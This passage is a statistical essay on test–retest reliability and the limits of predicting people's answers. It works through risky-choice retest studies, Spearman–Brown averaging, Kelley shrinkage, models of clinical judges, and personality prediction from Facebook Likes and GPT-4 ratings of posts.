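The stochastic version came closer to the observers' accuracy. In 28 comparisons of how often the model and the observer judged the boundary correctly, it differed significantly from the observer in only 4 or 6, while the deterministic version did so in 18 or 23 and was too accurate by about 6 to 8 points. The stochastic version is therefore the better choice for a researcher who wants simulated people to make as many mistakes as real ones, even though it is worse at predicting an observer's next answer.

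### Repeated gambles

Sifar and Srivastava (2022), in *Over-precise Predictions Cannot Identify Good Choice Models*, argue that models whose accuracy exceeds people's own consistency are not better models. They studied choices between a gamble and a safer option, such as 4.60 for certain or a gamble that paid 5.90 with probability 0.8 and lost 0.80 otherwise. Their 60 problems came from a 2010 tournament in which teams fitted models to people's choices on one set of problems and competed to predict choices on another.

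Fifty-eight people answered 30 problems a week for three weeks. Half of the first week's problems came back in the second week and the other half in the third. For each problem, Sifar and Srivastava calculated the share of people who took the gamble. Across problems, the shares from the first and second presentations correlated at 0.85, so one set of shares explained about 70% of the variance in the other. Models seemed to match people's choices more closely than people's own repeated choices did. The tournament's winning model had correlated at 0.92 and 0.94 with the tournament's own data, and a later model, BEAST, had reached 0.95 in another experiment.

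Sifar and Srivastava consider this precision illusory. They argue that if people respond differently to the same problem, a model that sees only the problem can't predict both responses correctly. They also use a general inequality between correlations to show that a model can't fit two differing sessions arbitrarily well. If the two sessions correlate at 0.85, a model that correlates at 0.98 with one can correlate at no more than 0.94 with the other.

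Their most direct evidence comes from fitting a model to one session and testing it on another. When they fitted the winning model to people's first answers to all the problems, its predictions correlated with those same answers at 0.93. When they fitted it to one presentation of the repeated problems and tested it on the other, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.87. They also tested 16 models of risky choice on their data, starting with one that just multiplies payoffs by probabilities. The best came close to the retest benchmarks for group choices without significantly exceeding them. They suspect that complex models have overfitted, learning peculiarities of particular datasets, partly because tournament teams can keep adjusting a model to do better on the same test data.

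Sifar and Srivastava's argument from inconsistency doesn't fully support their conclusion. When a person gives two different answers to the same question, neither a model nor one of those answers can predict both correctly. Sifar and Srivastava treat the choices from one session as "an ideal model for themselves", but their own example shows why this is wrong. If 20% of people take a gamble on Monday and 80% take it on Friday, they say the best prediction for both days is 50%, with a squared error of 0.09 each time. Using Monday's share to predict Friday's gives a squared error of 0.36, four times as large.

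The inequality doesn't make 0.85 a ceiling either. The two correlations in their example, 0.98 and 0.94, are both above it. The inequality would also allow a model to correlate at 0.96 with both sessions, but the model's predictions would have to capture some of the noise in each. If they capture none of it, the ceiling is √0.85, or about 0.92.

### Averages and individuals

Whether 0.92 applies to the tournament models is doubtful, because the 0.85 behind it isn't a fact about how consistent a person is. It describes averages. When Sifar and Srivastava average over more people, more of the individual noise cancels and the retest correlation rises. If the noise in different people's choices is unrelated, a standard result called the Spearman–Brown formula gives the new correlation for a group k times as large:

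new r = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

On average, 29 of the 58 people repeated each problem. With ten times as many people, the correlation would be about 0.98, even though no individual would be more consistent.

An earlier version of the study, Sifar and Srivastava's *Limits on Predictability of Risky Choice Behavior*, provides a check on this. In it, they analysed the problems repeated in the second and third weeks separately, so each problem had about half as many people's answers. The retest correlations were 0.78 and 0.67. Applied to the midpoint of those figures, the formula predicts 0.84 for the combined data, close to the 0.85 they later reported. They first called the retest figure an upper bound on achievable prediction, but in the later version they call it a benchmark and accept that higher correlations are technically possible.

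The result of the comparison also depends on group size. As the group grows, the retest correlation approaches 1, while a model's correlation can only approach the model's validity. Almost any decent model can beat the retest with ten people per problem, but the retest will beat any imperfect model once there are enough people per problem.

For individuals, Sifar and Srivastava used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which chance scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. The median person had a kappa of 0.32 with their own earlier choices. If someone takes the gamble half the time, that kappa means they make the same choice again 66% of the time, so the best possible model of that person would be right between 66% and 78% of the time. This inconsistency also explains the group result. If people change 34% of their choices at random, the shares for groups of 29 should have a mean squared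 difference between sessions of about 0.34 / 29 = 0.0117, and the observed figure was 0.0116.

None of the tournament models came near the individual ceiling. Their kappas were 0.08 to 0.14 on these data and about 0.22 on the tournament data. This isn't surprising, since they use only the problem as input and predict the same thing for everyone. The earlier version had reported a kappa of 0.25 for people's own consistency and 0.43 for a standard model on the tournament data, so the model appeared to beat individuals too. The later estimates reverse that order, and Sifar and Srivastava now see considerable room for better predictions of individuals.

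Some of the apparent noise in a person's choices may be a response to different information. In a second experiment, 47 people weren't told the odds and had to learn them by clicking on each option to see sample outcomes. Their median kappa was 0.33. On problems where a person's samples showed nearly the same difference in value between the options on both occasions, it was 0.73 or 0.78, depending on the set of repeated problems. A model given those samples therefore has a higher ceiling than a model given only the problem. Sifar and Srivastava accept this point, and limit their benchmark to models that use only the description of the problem.

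### Overfitting or a true gain

Group size explains part of the fall from 0.93 to 0.84 and 0.87. The 0.93 came from the first answers of all 58 people, while the tests between sessions had about half as many answers per problem. That difference alone would have lowered the score to about 0.89, even if the model were equally good in both cases. The rest of the fall could well be overfitting, since the 0.93 was measured on the same answers used to fit the model's parameters.

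But the scores between sessions are the ones that matter for the dispute, and they lie on either side of the retest correlation of 0.85. We would expect such scores if 0.85 were a ceiling, but also if the ceiling were 0.92 and the model captured the group's tendencies about as well as one session's answers reveal them. So the experiment can't tell these explanations apart.

In a better test, researchers would finalize the model before collecting the answers used to judge it. The same people would then answer the same problems on two new occasions, far enough apart to limit the effect of memory. Researchers would score the model and people's original answers against each new set, keeping the number of people per problem constant. If the model beat the original answers by a similar margin both times, its advantage would be real. A model that had only fitted the noise in the original answers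 would lose its advantage, because the new noise would be unrelated to the old.

Some of the problems should also be new to the model, so that it cannot have memorised them. The 2010 tournament did something similar, as the winner's correlation of 0.94 was for problems that teams had not used for fitting. A model probably could not fit the noise in answers it has never seen. However, the tournament did not retest the same people on the same problems, so the ceiling for that result is unknown. Predicting each person's choices separately would be more informative still, because the result would no longer depend on how many people the researchers had averaged.

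Sifar and Srivastava are right that a score above the true ceiling should arouse suspicion. In *Imprecise oracles impose limits to predictability in supervised learning*, they also reasonably object that a model in very high agreement with one set of choices varies less than people do, and so explains their behaviour poorly. The modal predictor leaves out people's variability, which makes it a bad simulation of a person but is also why it predicts their next answer so well.

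### Agreement between annotators

The same paper applies the argument to data that experts have labelled. Radiologists who look for pneumonia in chest X-rays agree with each other at a kappa of about 0.4, but some programs have reported accuracies above 90%. Sifar and Srivastava derive a minimum error rate from kappa and treat it as a limit on the program. Their equation relates the kappa between two sets of labels to how often those sets disagree, so the kappa between two radiologists gives the rate at which the radiologists disagree. That rate limits the program only if we assume that no program can match a radiologist better than another radiologist can, which is the point in dispute.

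The limits for choices give a fairer test. Suppose the program has to match a radiologist drawn at random from a large pool, so that p is the share of the pool who would see pneumonia in a given image. If radiologists report pneumonia in half of the images, a kappa of 0.4 means they agree 70% of the time. No program could then be right more than 82% of the time, so a score above 90% would be impossible. If they report it in a tenth of the images, the same kappa means 89% agreement and an upper limit of 94%, so the program's score would be possible.

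In the parallel dispute over whether agreement between annotators is a ceiling, Boguslav and Cohen listed programs that had scored above it. Richie and colleagues added simulations in which annotators made random errors and also followed different rules. They found that a program could beat the annotators' agreement, especially in those conditions, but only if its form was reasonably well suited to the task. They think programs rarely met this requirement in the past, which would explain why agreement looked like a ceiling for so long, and they expect more programs to meet it as datasets and models grow.

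Beating the agreement between annotators can be much easier than beating one person's agreement with themselves. Suppose two-thirds of annotators would always call a certain tweet toxic and the other third never would. Two annotators picked at random agree 4/9 + 1/9 = 56% of the time, while a program that always labels the tweet toxic matches a random annotator 67% of the time. But every annotator is perfectly consistent, so asking any of them again would predict their label with certainty, whereas the program is always wrong about the third who never call the tweet toxic.

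## How a model could estimate the stable component better than one answer does

When the retest correlation is 0.64, a single answer has a validity of 0.80, and a model has to exceed that to beat the retest. This doesn't require deep insight into people, because one answer contains a good deal of noise and a model can draw on more than one answer or correct the answer it has. The calculations here use r = 0.64 and scale answers to a variance of 1, so 0.64 of the variance is stable and 0.36 is noise.

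### Averaging repeated answers

Suppose the interviewer asks Marta about the road charge on three occasions. Averaging her answers keeps her whole stable component and cancels part of the noise. If the noise is independent between occasions, its variance in the average is 0.36 / 3 = 0.12, and the reliability of the average is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.12) = 0.84. The Spearman–Brown formula, kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), gives the same figure, with k now standing for the number of answers from one person. The validity of the average is the square root of 0.84, or 0.92. Averages of three answers therefore correlate at 0.92 × 0.80 = 0.73 with people's next answers, compared with 0.64 for single answers. Two answers would give 0.71 and ten would give 0.78, but no number of answers could give more than 0.80.

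The formula fits real data well enough that researchers rediscovered it during the work behind *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*. They noticed a simple pattern in reliability data, asked physicists to derive it, and were ready to submit it as a discovery when they found that Charles Spearman and William Brown had each described it long before.

*Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* explains that the formula assumes the noise terms are independent and equally large. If Marta half remembers her earlier answers, her three answers contain less information than three independent ones would. With a correlation of 0.5 between the noise terms, the noise variance of the average is 0.24 instead of 0.12. The average then correlates at only 0.68 with an answer given after she has forgotten the others.

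Vul and Pashler (2008) ran the best-known experiment on averaging one person's answers. They asked people eight general knowledge questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess for each. Some people made the second guesses immediately and others three weeks later. In *Measuring the crowd within again*, Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) registered their plan in advance and repeated the experiment with 611 students. The table gives the mean squared errors.

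| | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, immediately | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler, after three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues, immediately | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues, after three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 |

Part of this result was mathematically guaranteed, because the squared error of an average can never exceed the mean of the two separate squared errors. But the second guesses were worse than the first, so averaging the two could easily have produced a larger error than the first guess alone. The average had a smaller error in all four groups. Steegen and colleagues also list four earlier attempts to replicate the immediate version. Two found the improvement, and the other two found gains small enough to be due to chance.

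Waiting between the two guesses should help because it makes them less dependent on each other, but the evidence is mixed. In the original experiment, the delay produced a statistically significant increase in the gain over the first guess but not in the gain over the second. The replication found the reverse. *Reducing the Sampling Dependency Between Visual Numerosity Estimates Improves Aggregated Estimation Accuracy* (Azarov, Sanborn and colleagues, 2025) supports the general idea with a different task, in which people estimate numbers of objects by eye.

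These experiments measured error against the true percentage, which doesn't depend on what the person wants. Averaging removes only noise, and most of the error wasn't noise. In the immediate group of Steegen and colleagues, single guesses had a mean squared error of 602 (halfway between 589 and 615), and averaging two of them removed 61. If the noise was independent and equally large in both guesses, averaging any number of further guesses would remove at most another 61, leaving an error of about 480. This remaining error came from people's stable guesses about airports being far from the truth. That distance doesn't matter when predicting what they will guess next time, so averaging can help there by removing noise.

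### Pulling an answer towards the group mean

A model with only one answer from Marta can still improve on it by pulling it towards the group mean. Truman Kelley, the psychologist who worried about memory in repeated tests, gave a formula for this:

estimate = r × answer + (1 − r) × group mean.

With a group mean of 4, Marta's 5 becomes 0.64 × 5 + 0.36 × 4 = 4.64. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage. The average squared error in estimating people's stable components is 0.36, the noise variance, for unadjusted answers and r(1 − r), or 0.23, for Kelley's estimates. When the target is a fresh answer, its own noise adds 0.36 to both errors, giving the earlier values of 0.72 and 0.59.

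This improvement doesn't show up in a correlation, because Kelley's formula moves everyone 36% of the way towards the same mean and keeps people in the same order on the question. The formula alone therefore can't raise a model's correlation above the retest correlation.

Brennan (2012) points out in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory* that the order can change if different people's estimates move towards different means. Suppose drivers average 3 on the road charge and cyclists average 6, and reliability is 0.64 within each group. A driver who answers 5 gets an estimate of 4.28 and a cyclist who answers 4 gets 4.72, so the cyclist ranks above the driver despite giving the less favourable answer.

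Marta could reasonably complain that this replaces part of her opinion with other people's. Brennan notes that, in theory, a person has as many of these estimates as she has subgroups. Marta may be a driver, a parent and a resident of the city centre, and each group would give her a different estimate. He also objects that the estimates are biased. If the interviewer asked Marta a hundred times and applied Kelley's formula to every answer, the estimates would average too close to the group mean, whereas her raw answers would average 5.4.

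The formula makes the estimate worse for one of her two actual answers and better for the other. It turns her 5 into 4.64, which is further from 5.4, and her 6 into 5.28, which is much closer.

How often it helps depends on how unusual a person is. Let d be the distance between someone's stable component and the group mean, in standard deviations of answers. Their raw answer has an expected squared error of 1 − r, whatever d is. Kelley's estimate has an expected squared error of

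r²(1 − r) + (1 − r)²d².

The first term is the noise that remains after shrinkage, and the second is the bias, which grows with the square of the distance.

| Distance from the group mean | Raw answer | Kelley's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 1.28 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.67 |

Kelley's formula and a person's raw answer have the same expected error when d, the distance of the person's stable component from the mean, is √(1 + r), here 1.28. If stable components follow a bell curve, the formula gives a better estimate for about 89% of people and a worse one for the 11% who are further from the mean than that. It cuts the expected error by more than half for people near the mean, but nearly doubles it for someone two standard deviations away.

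So the complaint is correct for the few people who are unusual, but a single answer doesn't identify them. Among people who give a very high answer, some have a very high stable component, and others have a moderately high one and happened to answer higher than usual that day. If the bell-curve assumptions hold, Kelley's estimate is right on average across everyone who gave that answer, but it is too low for some and too high for others, and telling them apart takes more evidence.

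Asking again is one way to get that evidence. An average of three answers has a reliability of 0.84, so the formula gives it a weight of 0.84 and the group mean a weight of 0.16. The expected error for the person two standard deviations out then falls from 0.67 to 0.18. The raw average still has a lower error, 0.12, but the formula does much less harm than before.

Brennan thinks a smaller error variance isn't reason enough to prefer these estimates. His doubts seem strongest when the estimate is used to make decisions about the person, as an exam mark is. Two candidates who gave the same answers could get different marks because they belong to different groups. But the smaller error is a good reason to prefer these estimates if the only aim is to predict the next answer as accurately as possible.

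### Using answers to related questions

A model may also have Marta's answers to questions about bus lanes, parking fees and petrol tax. These are evidence of her attitude to cars in cities, and the noise in them is unrelated to the noise in her answer on the road charge.

How much they help depends on how closely people's stable components on the different questions go together. Let g be the correlation between the stable components of any two of the questions, including the road charge, and let every question have reliability r. Two answers to different questions then correlate at rg. If the model averages the answers to m related questions and uses the average to predict the stable component on the road charge, its validity is

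v = g × √(mr / (1 + (m − 1)rg)).

Suppose g is 0.8, so the questions are nearly rewordings of each other. One related answer has a validity of 0.64. Four together have a validity of 0.80, about the same as one answer to the question itself. Ten together have a validity of 0.85 and correlate at 0.68 with the next answer, which is higher than the retest correlation.

With g at 0.5, ten related answers have a validity of only 0.64. Adding questions helps less and less, because v can't rise above the square root of g, here 0.71. An average of related answers can therefore beat a direct answer only if g is greater than r, however many questions it covers. The average can't capture whatever is peculiar to the one question. If Marta favours the road charge because her daughter has asthma and lives beside the main road, her views on petrol tax may not reflect this. A model with varied information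 about her could do better than a plain average, but only if some of that information is connected with the asthma.

Psychologists have used a version of this method since the 1960s to model expert judges, with other cases judged by the same expert as the related questions. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used 29 clinical psychologists' ratings of how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Each patient was described by 11 scores from a personality test. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's own ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses. He then compared the psychologist's ratings and the model's ratings with the diagnoses.

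The typical psychologist's ratings correlated at 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's at 0.31. In five of the seven groups of patients, the typical model did better than the typical psychologist. Goldberg reports that the models also tended to do better than the psychologists when he built them on a small set of cases and tested them on new ones.

His explanation is that clinicians get bored, tired and distracted, while a formula gives the same output for the same scores every time. His data let us put numbers on this, using an equation that splits a judge's accuracy into two parts:

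judge's accuracy = R × model's accuracy + contribution of the judge's departures from the model.

R is the correlation between the model's output and the judge's ratings, which averaged 0.77. The first part is 0.77 × 0.31, or about 0.24, and the second part was about 0.05. (Rounding accounts for the small difference from 0.28.) Removing the departures gained the model 0.07 by eliminating noise, but lost it 0.05 because the psychologists did see something in the profiles that the weighted sum missed. The gain was slightly larger than the loss, so the model was more accurate overall.

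Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists provides a check on this. The averaged ratings correlated at 0.35 with the diagnoses, while a model of those averages correlated at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so modelling had little left to remove and slightly lowered the correlation.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2008), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected results from 249 judgment tasks studied over about five decades. Meta-analyses of this literature generally support Goldberg's result. They find that models of judges are slightly more accurate than the judges, with large differences between studies. The advantage seems to be greater when the criterion is an objective fact than when it is somebody's subjective assessment.

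Goldberg scored psychologists and models against a diagnosis that other people had made, not against what the psychologist would say about the same patient on another day or what the psychologist wanted. A model could therefore come closer to the diagnosis while moving away from the psychologist's stable opinion. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* supports this possibility with evidence that even formulas with equal weights on every score predict better than clinical intuition. Equal weights are not fitted to any particular judge, so a formula can predict better than a judge without capturing how that judge weighs the scores.

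More relevant is Goldberg's remark, in his review of earlier research, that for many common clinical decisions a simple weighted sum predicts a judge's responses about as well as a second set of the judge's own responses would, given their reliability. If a model correlates with a judge's ratings at about r, the judge's reliability, its validity must be about √r, the same as that of one rating. On this reading, simple models of experts predicted about as well as a retest by 1970, but on tasks where every case was described by the same short list of numbers, and Marta's opinions don't come in that form.

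### Combining a model with one answer

A model that predicts less well than a person's own answer can still improve the estimate when combined with that answer. A model with a validity of only 0.50 would correlate at 0.40 with the next answer, far below the retest correlation of 0.64. It would still contain information that the answer lacks, as long as its errors are independent of the noise in the answer.

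To combine the two, we work out how much signal each has relative to its noise. For the answer this ratio is r/(1 − r), and for the model it is v²/(1 − v²). Ratios from independent sources add up:

S = r/(1 − r) + v²/(1 − v²).

The best weighted combination explains a share S/(1 + S) of the variance in stable components. In the example, S is 0.64/0.36 + 0.25/0.75 = 1.78 + 0.33 = 2.11, and the share is 2.11/3.11, or 0.68. The combination's validity is the square root of that share, 0.82, so the combination correlates with the next answer at 0.82 × 0.80 = 0.66. The gain over 0.64 is small, but it comes from a model that many researchers would consider useless for predicting individuals.

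Spearman–Brown is a special case of this formula. Three answers have a ratio of 3 × 1.78 = 5.33, which gives 5.33/6.33 = 0.84, as before. We can therefore measure a model's contribution in answers. A model with validity 0.50 has a ratio of 0.33, so it contributes about a fifth (0.33/1.78) of what a second answer from the person would.

The best weights come from Kelley's formula with the model's prediction in place of the group mean. If the prediction is already on the right scale, the weight on the person's own answer is r(1 − v²)/(1 − rv²), and the rest goes to the model's prediction. When v is 0.50, the answer gets a weight of 0.57 and the prediction gets 0.43. If the model predicts 4.8 for Marta, who answered 5, the combined estimate is 4.91. This is closer to her 5.4 than the 4.64 obtained using the group mean.

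| Validity of the model | Worth in answers | Weight on the person's answer | Model alone, correlation with next answer | Combination, correlation with next answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 2.40 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Even a model with a validity of 0.90, which easily beats the retest on its own, predicts better when combined with the person's answer. The weight on the answer reaches zero only if the model is perfect. For the most accurate prediction, it is therefore still worth asking the person, unless the improvement is too small to justify the effort or expense.

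The same problem comes up in automated essay scoring, where a program's measurements can supplement a human mark. *Linear Prediction of a True Score From a Direct Estimate* (Haberman and Qian, 2007) covers the general case of predicting a true score from one direct estimate and several derived ones.

Independent errors matter here as much as they do for averaging. A model with a validity of 0.50 and independent errors correlates at 0.40 with the person's answer. If the model's information came from an interview on the same bad afternoon as the answer, that correlation would be higher, because the model would partly repeat the answer's noise. At a correlation of 0.50, the combination would reach 0.65 instead of 0.66, and at about 0.63 the model would add nothing.

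Combining the model's prediction with a person's answer also changes whose estimates shrinkage makes worse. If the model's validity is 0.50 and all the distributions are normal, about 10% of people would get a worse estimate than their own raw answer, nearly as many as the 11% under Kelley's formula. About 60% of them would also have got a worse estimate under that formula. The combination does badly for people far from what the model predicts for them, rather than for people far from the average. Shrinkage no longer does much harm to the estimate for a cyclist who is strongly in favour of the road charge, as the model predicts for cyclists. It does more harm than before to the estimate for a driver who favours the charge just as strongly, for reasons the model has no information about.

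## What the comparison of algorithms with friends as judges of personality shows

The best-known claim that a program can know people better than they know themselves comes from personality research. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared a statistical model's judgments of people's personalities with those of their friends and relatives. A year later, *Predicting Psychology from Social Media Data* (Stillwell, 2016), the abstract of a talk, claimed that in some instances "the computer knows you better than you know yourself". Some evidence in the 2015 paper supports this claim, but the comparison with friends that made the paper famous does not.

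### Likes against friends

The judgments concerned the Big Five, the traits most personality researchers use: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). Through a Facebook app called myPersonality, 86,220 volunteers filled in a 100-item questionnaire, with 20 items for each trait. They also shared their Likes, which were the bands, films, brands and other pages they had endorsed on the site.

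The model gave each Like a weight for each trait, so a person's predicted openness was the sum of the openness weights of everything they had liked. With so many different Likes, ordinary regression would have fitted a lot of noise. Youyou and colleagues therefore used LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many weights to zero. They tested the model by cross-validation, fitting the weights on some volunteers and predicting the scores of others.

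The human judges were friends and relatives whom users had invited to rate them. According to *Facebook's Infection*, a University of Cambridge press release about the study, these judges answered a 10-item version of the questionnaire. There was one judge for each of 17,622 users and two for each of another 14,410.

Youyou and colleagues report that the model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with people's self-ratings across the five traits, compared with 0.49 for the friends' ratings. The model did better with more Likes. The researchers also used a meta-analysis of earlier studies to compare the model with particular kinds of judge.

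| Judge | Likes the model needed to do better |
|---|---|
| Work colleague | 10 |
| Friend or housemate | 70 |
| Parent or sibling | 150 |
| Spouse | 300 |

The average user had about 227 Likes, enough for the model to beat a sibling but not a spouse.

The model had learned from tens of thousands of self-ratings how people with particular Likes describe themselves on this questionnaire. The friends had no such training, which gave the model an advantage that has little to do with insight into character. Its margin over friends is also smaller than it looks, because a single friend's rating is noisy. If two friends' ratings correlated at 0.40 with each other, their average would correlate with self-ratings at 0.49 × √(2 / 1.4), or about 0.59, higher than the model's 0.56.

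### Self-ratings as the standard

This comparison can't show that a model predicts people's personalities better than their own answers do, whether the model or the friends score higher. It scores every judge by agreement with the person's self-rating, so any disagreement between the model and the person counts as the model's error.

The model was far worse than people's last self-ratings at predicting their next ones, although it could in principle have been better. A retest correlation of 0.80 is plausible for a 20-question trait scale. If that is the correlation, the model's validity is at most 0.56 / √0.80, or 0.63, while the validity of one completed questionnaire is √0.80, or 0.89. The signal-to-noise ratio is 4 for the questionnaire, or 0.2 per question, and about 0.64 for the model. All of a person's Likes together therefore give about as much information as three of the 20 questions.

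More Likes would improve the model's predictions only a little. *Assessment of individual differences in online social networks using machine learning* (Idani, 2017), a thesis based on the same app's data, reports an average correlation of 0.62 between predictions from one half of a person's Likes and predictions from the other half. By the Spearman–Brown formula, predictions from all the Likes would have a reliability of 0.77. An unlimited supply of similar Likes would raise the correlation with self-ratings from 0.56 to about 0.64 (0.56 / √0.77), still well below 0.80.

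In 2013, Kosinski and his colleagues made a stronger-sounding claim based on the Likes of over 58,000 American users. Bleidorn and Hopwood (2019) recount in *Using Machine Learning to Advance Personality Assessment and Theory* that the study suggested prediction accuracy for some psychological traits approached the retest accuracy of a standard personality test. The study's highest correlation for any Big Five trait was 0.43, for openness. A retest correlation only slightly above 0.43 would be unusually low for a standard test, so the comparison may reflect the test's low reliability more than the model's accuracy.

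Later researchers predicted personality from posts instead of Likes. A team led by Gregory Park (a different Park from the one behind the two-week survey retest) trained a model on the words and phrases in the status updates of 66,732 Facebook users. Peters and Matz (2024), in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, did not train a model. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two LLMs from OpenAI, the latest 200 status updates from each of 1,000 users and asked them to rate each user from 1 to 5 on each trait. The table shows correlations with self-ratings. The figures for Youyou and colleagues are for users with more than 200 Likes.

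| Trait | Likes, Kosinski's 2013 model | Likes, Youyou and colleagues | Posts, Gregory Park's model | Posts, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Neuroticism | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

GPT-4 came impressively close to a model trained for the purpose, but an average correlation of 0.31 is a weak guide to any one person. Noise in GPT-4's own ratings explains little of the shortfall. Peters and Matz ran every rating three times and averaged the results. GPT-4 was least consistent on openness, where the rounds correlated at 0.73. The average of three such rounds has a reliability of 0.89, so removing the remaining noise would raise the correlation for openness only from 0.33 to 0.35. Many more posts wouldn't have helped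 much either, since most of the correlations were near their maximum well before the 200th post. Both LLMs are now several generations old, and a newer one might infer more from the same posts, but it couldn't recover information missing from them.

Peters and Matz also had friends' ratings for 68 of the users and concluded that the LLMs were about as accurate as human observers. The friends' ratings correlated with self-ratings at 0.30 on average, far below the 0.49 in the earlier study. With 68 people, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.11, so this comparison could easily have come out differently. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* (Allik, Borkenau and colleagues, 2015) gives about 0.40 as the usual correlation between self-ratings and ratings by someone who knows the person well. A model can therefore look better or worse than a friend depending on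 which friends researchers compare it with.

### Errors that people repeat

Marta might describe herself as well organised on every questionnaire, although she often keeps her friends waiting. The stable component of her answers would include this mistake.

Psychologists have evidence that other people judge some of a person's traits more accurately than the person does. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, had 165 people rate themselves and collected ratings of each from four friends and up to four strangers. The participants then took a series of behavioural tests, which served as the standard for accuracy. Self-ratings were the most accurate for traits related to neuroticism, which others can't easily observe. Friends' ratings were the most accurate for traits related to intellect, where people have an obvious motive to flatter themselves. For extraversion, participants,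 friends and strangers were about equally accurate.

Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, combined results from 263 samples and found that ratings by others predicted academic achievement and job performance substantially better than self-ratings did. Both studies tested the ratings against something other than the person's own description. An exam mark can help confirm a friend's opinion of someone's intellect, but there is no comparable test of whether Marta wants a road charge.

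A model trained on self-ratings could also correct some self-flattery, for the same reason that Goldberg's models of clinical psychologists could be more accurate than the psychologists. If self-ratings are right on average, the model learns which Likes go with being well organised. Marta's private exaggeration is unrelated to her Likes, so it doesn't affect the model's prediction for her. But if fans of productivity gurus all overrate how organised they are, the model learns to overrate them too.

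The correlation of 0.56 between the model's predictions and people's self-ratings is compatible with the model being either worse or better than people at judging their traits. Suppose self-ratings correlate at s with the trait as it shows in people's conduct, and the model's predictions correlate with it at p. If the errors in the self-ratings and the predictions are unrelated, the two correlate with each other at p × s. This product is about 0.56 when s is 0.89 and p is 0.63, in which case people know themselves much better than the model does. It is also 0.56 when s is 0.70 and p is 0.80, in which case the model is the better judge.

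Youyou's later work interprets a gap between the self-rating and the prediction differently from Stillwell. In *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being* (2020), Bailey, Matz, Youyou and colleagues compared the self-ratings of 10,560 Facebook users with the traits predicted from their Likes. They took the self-rating as the person's view of themselves and any departure from it on Facebook as an attempt to look better. Users whose Likes matched their self-ratings more closely reported slightly higher life satisfaction. A match one standard deviation closer went with life satisfaction 0.11 standard deviations higher, or 0.05 after controlling for the traits themselves and how extreme they were.

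This result fits poorly with the idea of an idealised online self. When Bailey and colleagues analysed the two directions of the gap separately, they found lower well-being among people who rated themselves more favourably than their Facebook behaviour suggested. People who idealised themselves on Facebook would show the opposite gap. A correlation of 0.56 also leaves 69% of the variance in self-ratings unexplained, and much of any individual's gap is probably the model's error.

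### Predicting things outside the questionnaire

Youyou and colleagues also tested more than agreement with self-ratings. They used trait scores from the model, from friends and from people themselves to predict 13 other facts about people that earlier research had linked to personality. The model's scores predicted outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health more accurately than friends' ratings did. They also predicted four of the 13 more accurately than self-ratings did: substance use, field of study, Facebook network size and Facebook activity.

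This is the finding behind Stillwell's remark. It is limited, because self-ratings did better on most of the other outcomes. Idani lists life satisfaction, values, sensational interests and self-monitoring (how far people adjust their behaviour to the company they are in). He also says that self-reports "consistently" outperform such models on outside criteria, but this overlooks the four outcomes on which they did not.

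If the model predicted those four outcomes better because it measured personality better, its advantage should carry over to other outcomes. Suppose an outcome correlates at 0.30 with a trait and has no other connection with the self-ratings or the predictions. When s is 0.70 and p is 0.80, self-ratings correlate with the outcome at 0.21 and predictions at 0.24. For another outcome of the same trait, the correlation would still be higher for predictions than for self-ratings, by the same ratio. A model that does better than self-ratings on four outcomes and worse on most of the rest doesn't fit this pattern well.

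Two things weaken that argument. The 13 outcomes depend on different traits, and the model may rate some traits more accurately than others. People also reported many of the outcomes themselves. Someone who habitually gives cheerful answers will give them about both her personality and her satisfaction with life, which favours the self-ratings even if they are no more accurate.

The rival explanation is that Likes contain information about the outcomes that is independent of personality. This is hard to deny for two of the four outcomes, network size and activity on Facebook, because they come from the same site as the Likes. Field of study has a similar problem. A physics student may like pages about physics, and if physics students also tend to be less extraverted, the model will give those Likes a negative weight for extraversion. Its extraversion score will then help to identify physics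 students, including the extraverted ones.

Very little direct information is enough to reverse the ranking. Suppose people really do judge themselves better, with s at 0.89 and p at 0.63. For an outcome that correlates at 0.30 with the trait, self-ratings then score 0.27 and predictions 0.19. If the errors in the predictions correlate at e with the part of the outcome that the trait does not explain, the predictions instead score

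0.30p + e√(1 − p²)√(1 − 0.30²), or about 0.19 + 0.74e.

They overtake the self-ratings once e exceeds about 0.11. The model with live traffic data had the same kind of advantage in predicting Marta's answers.

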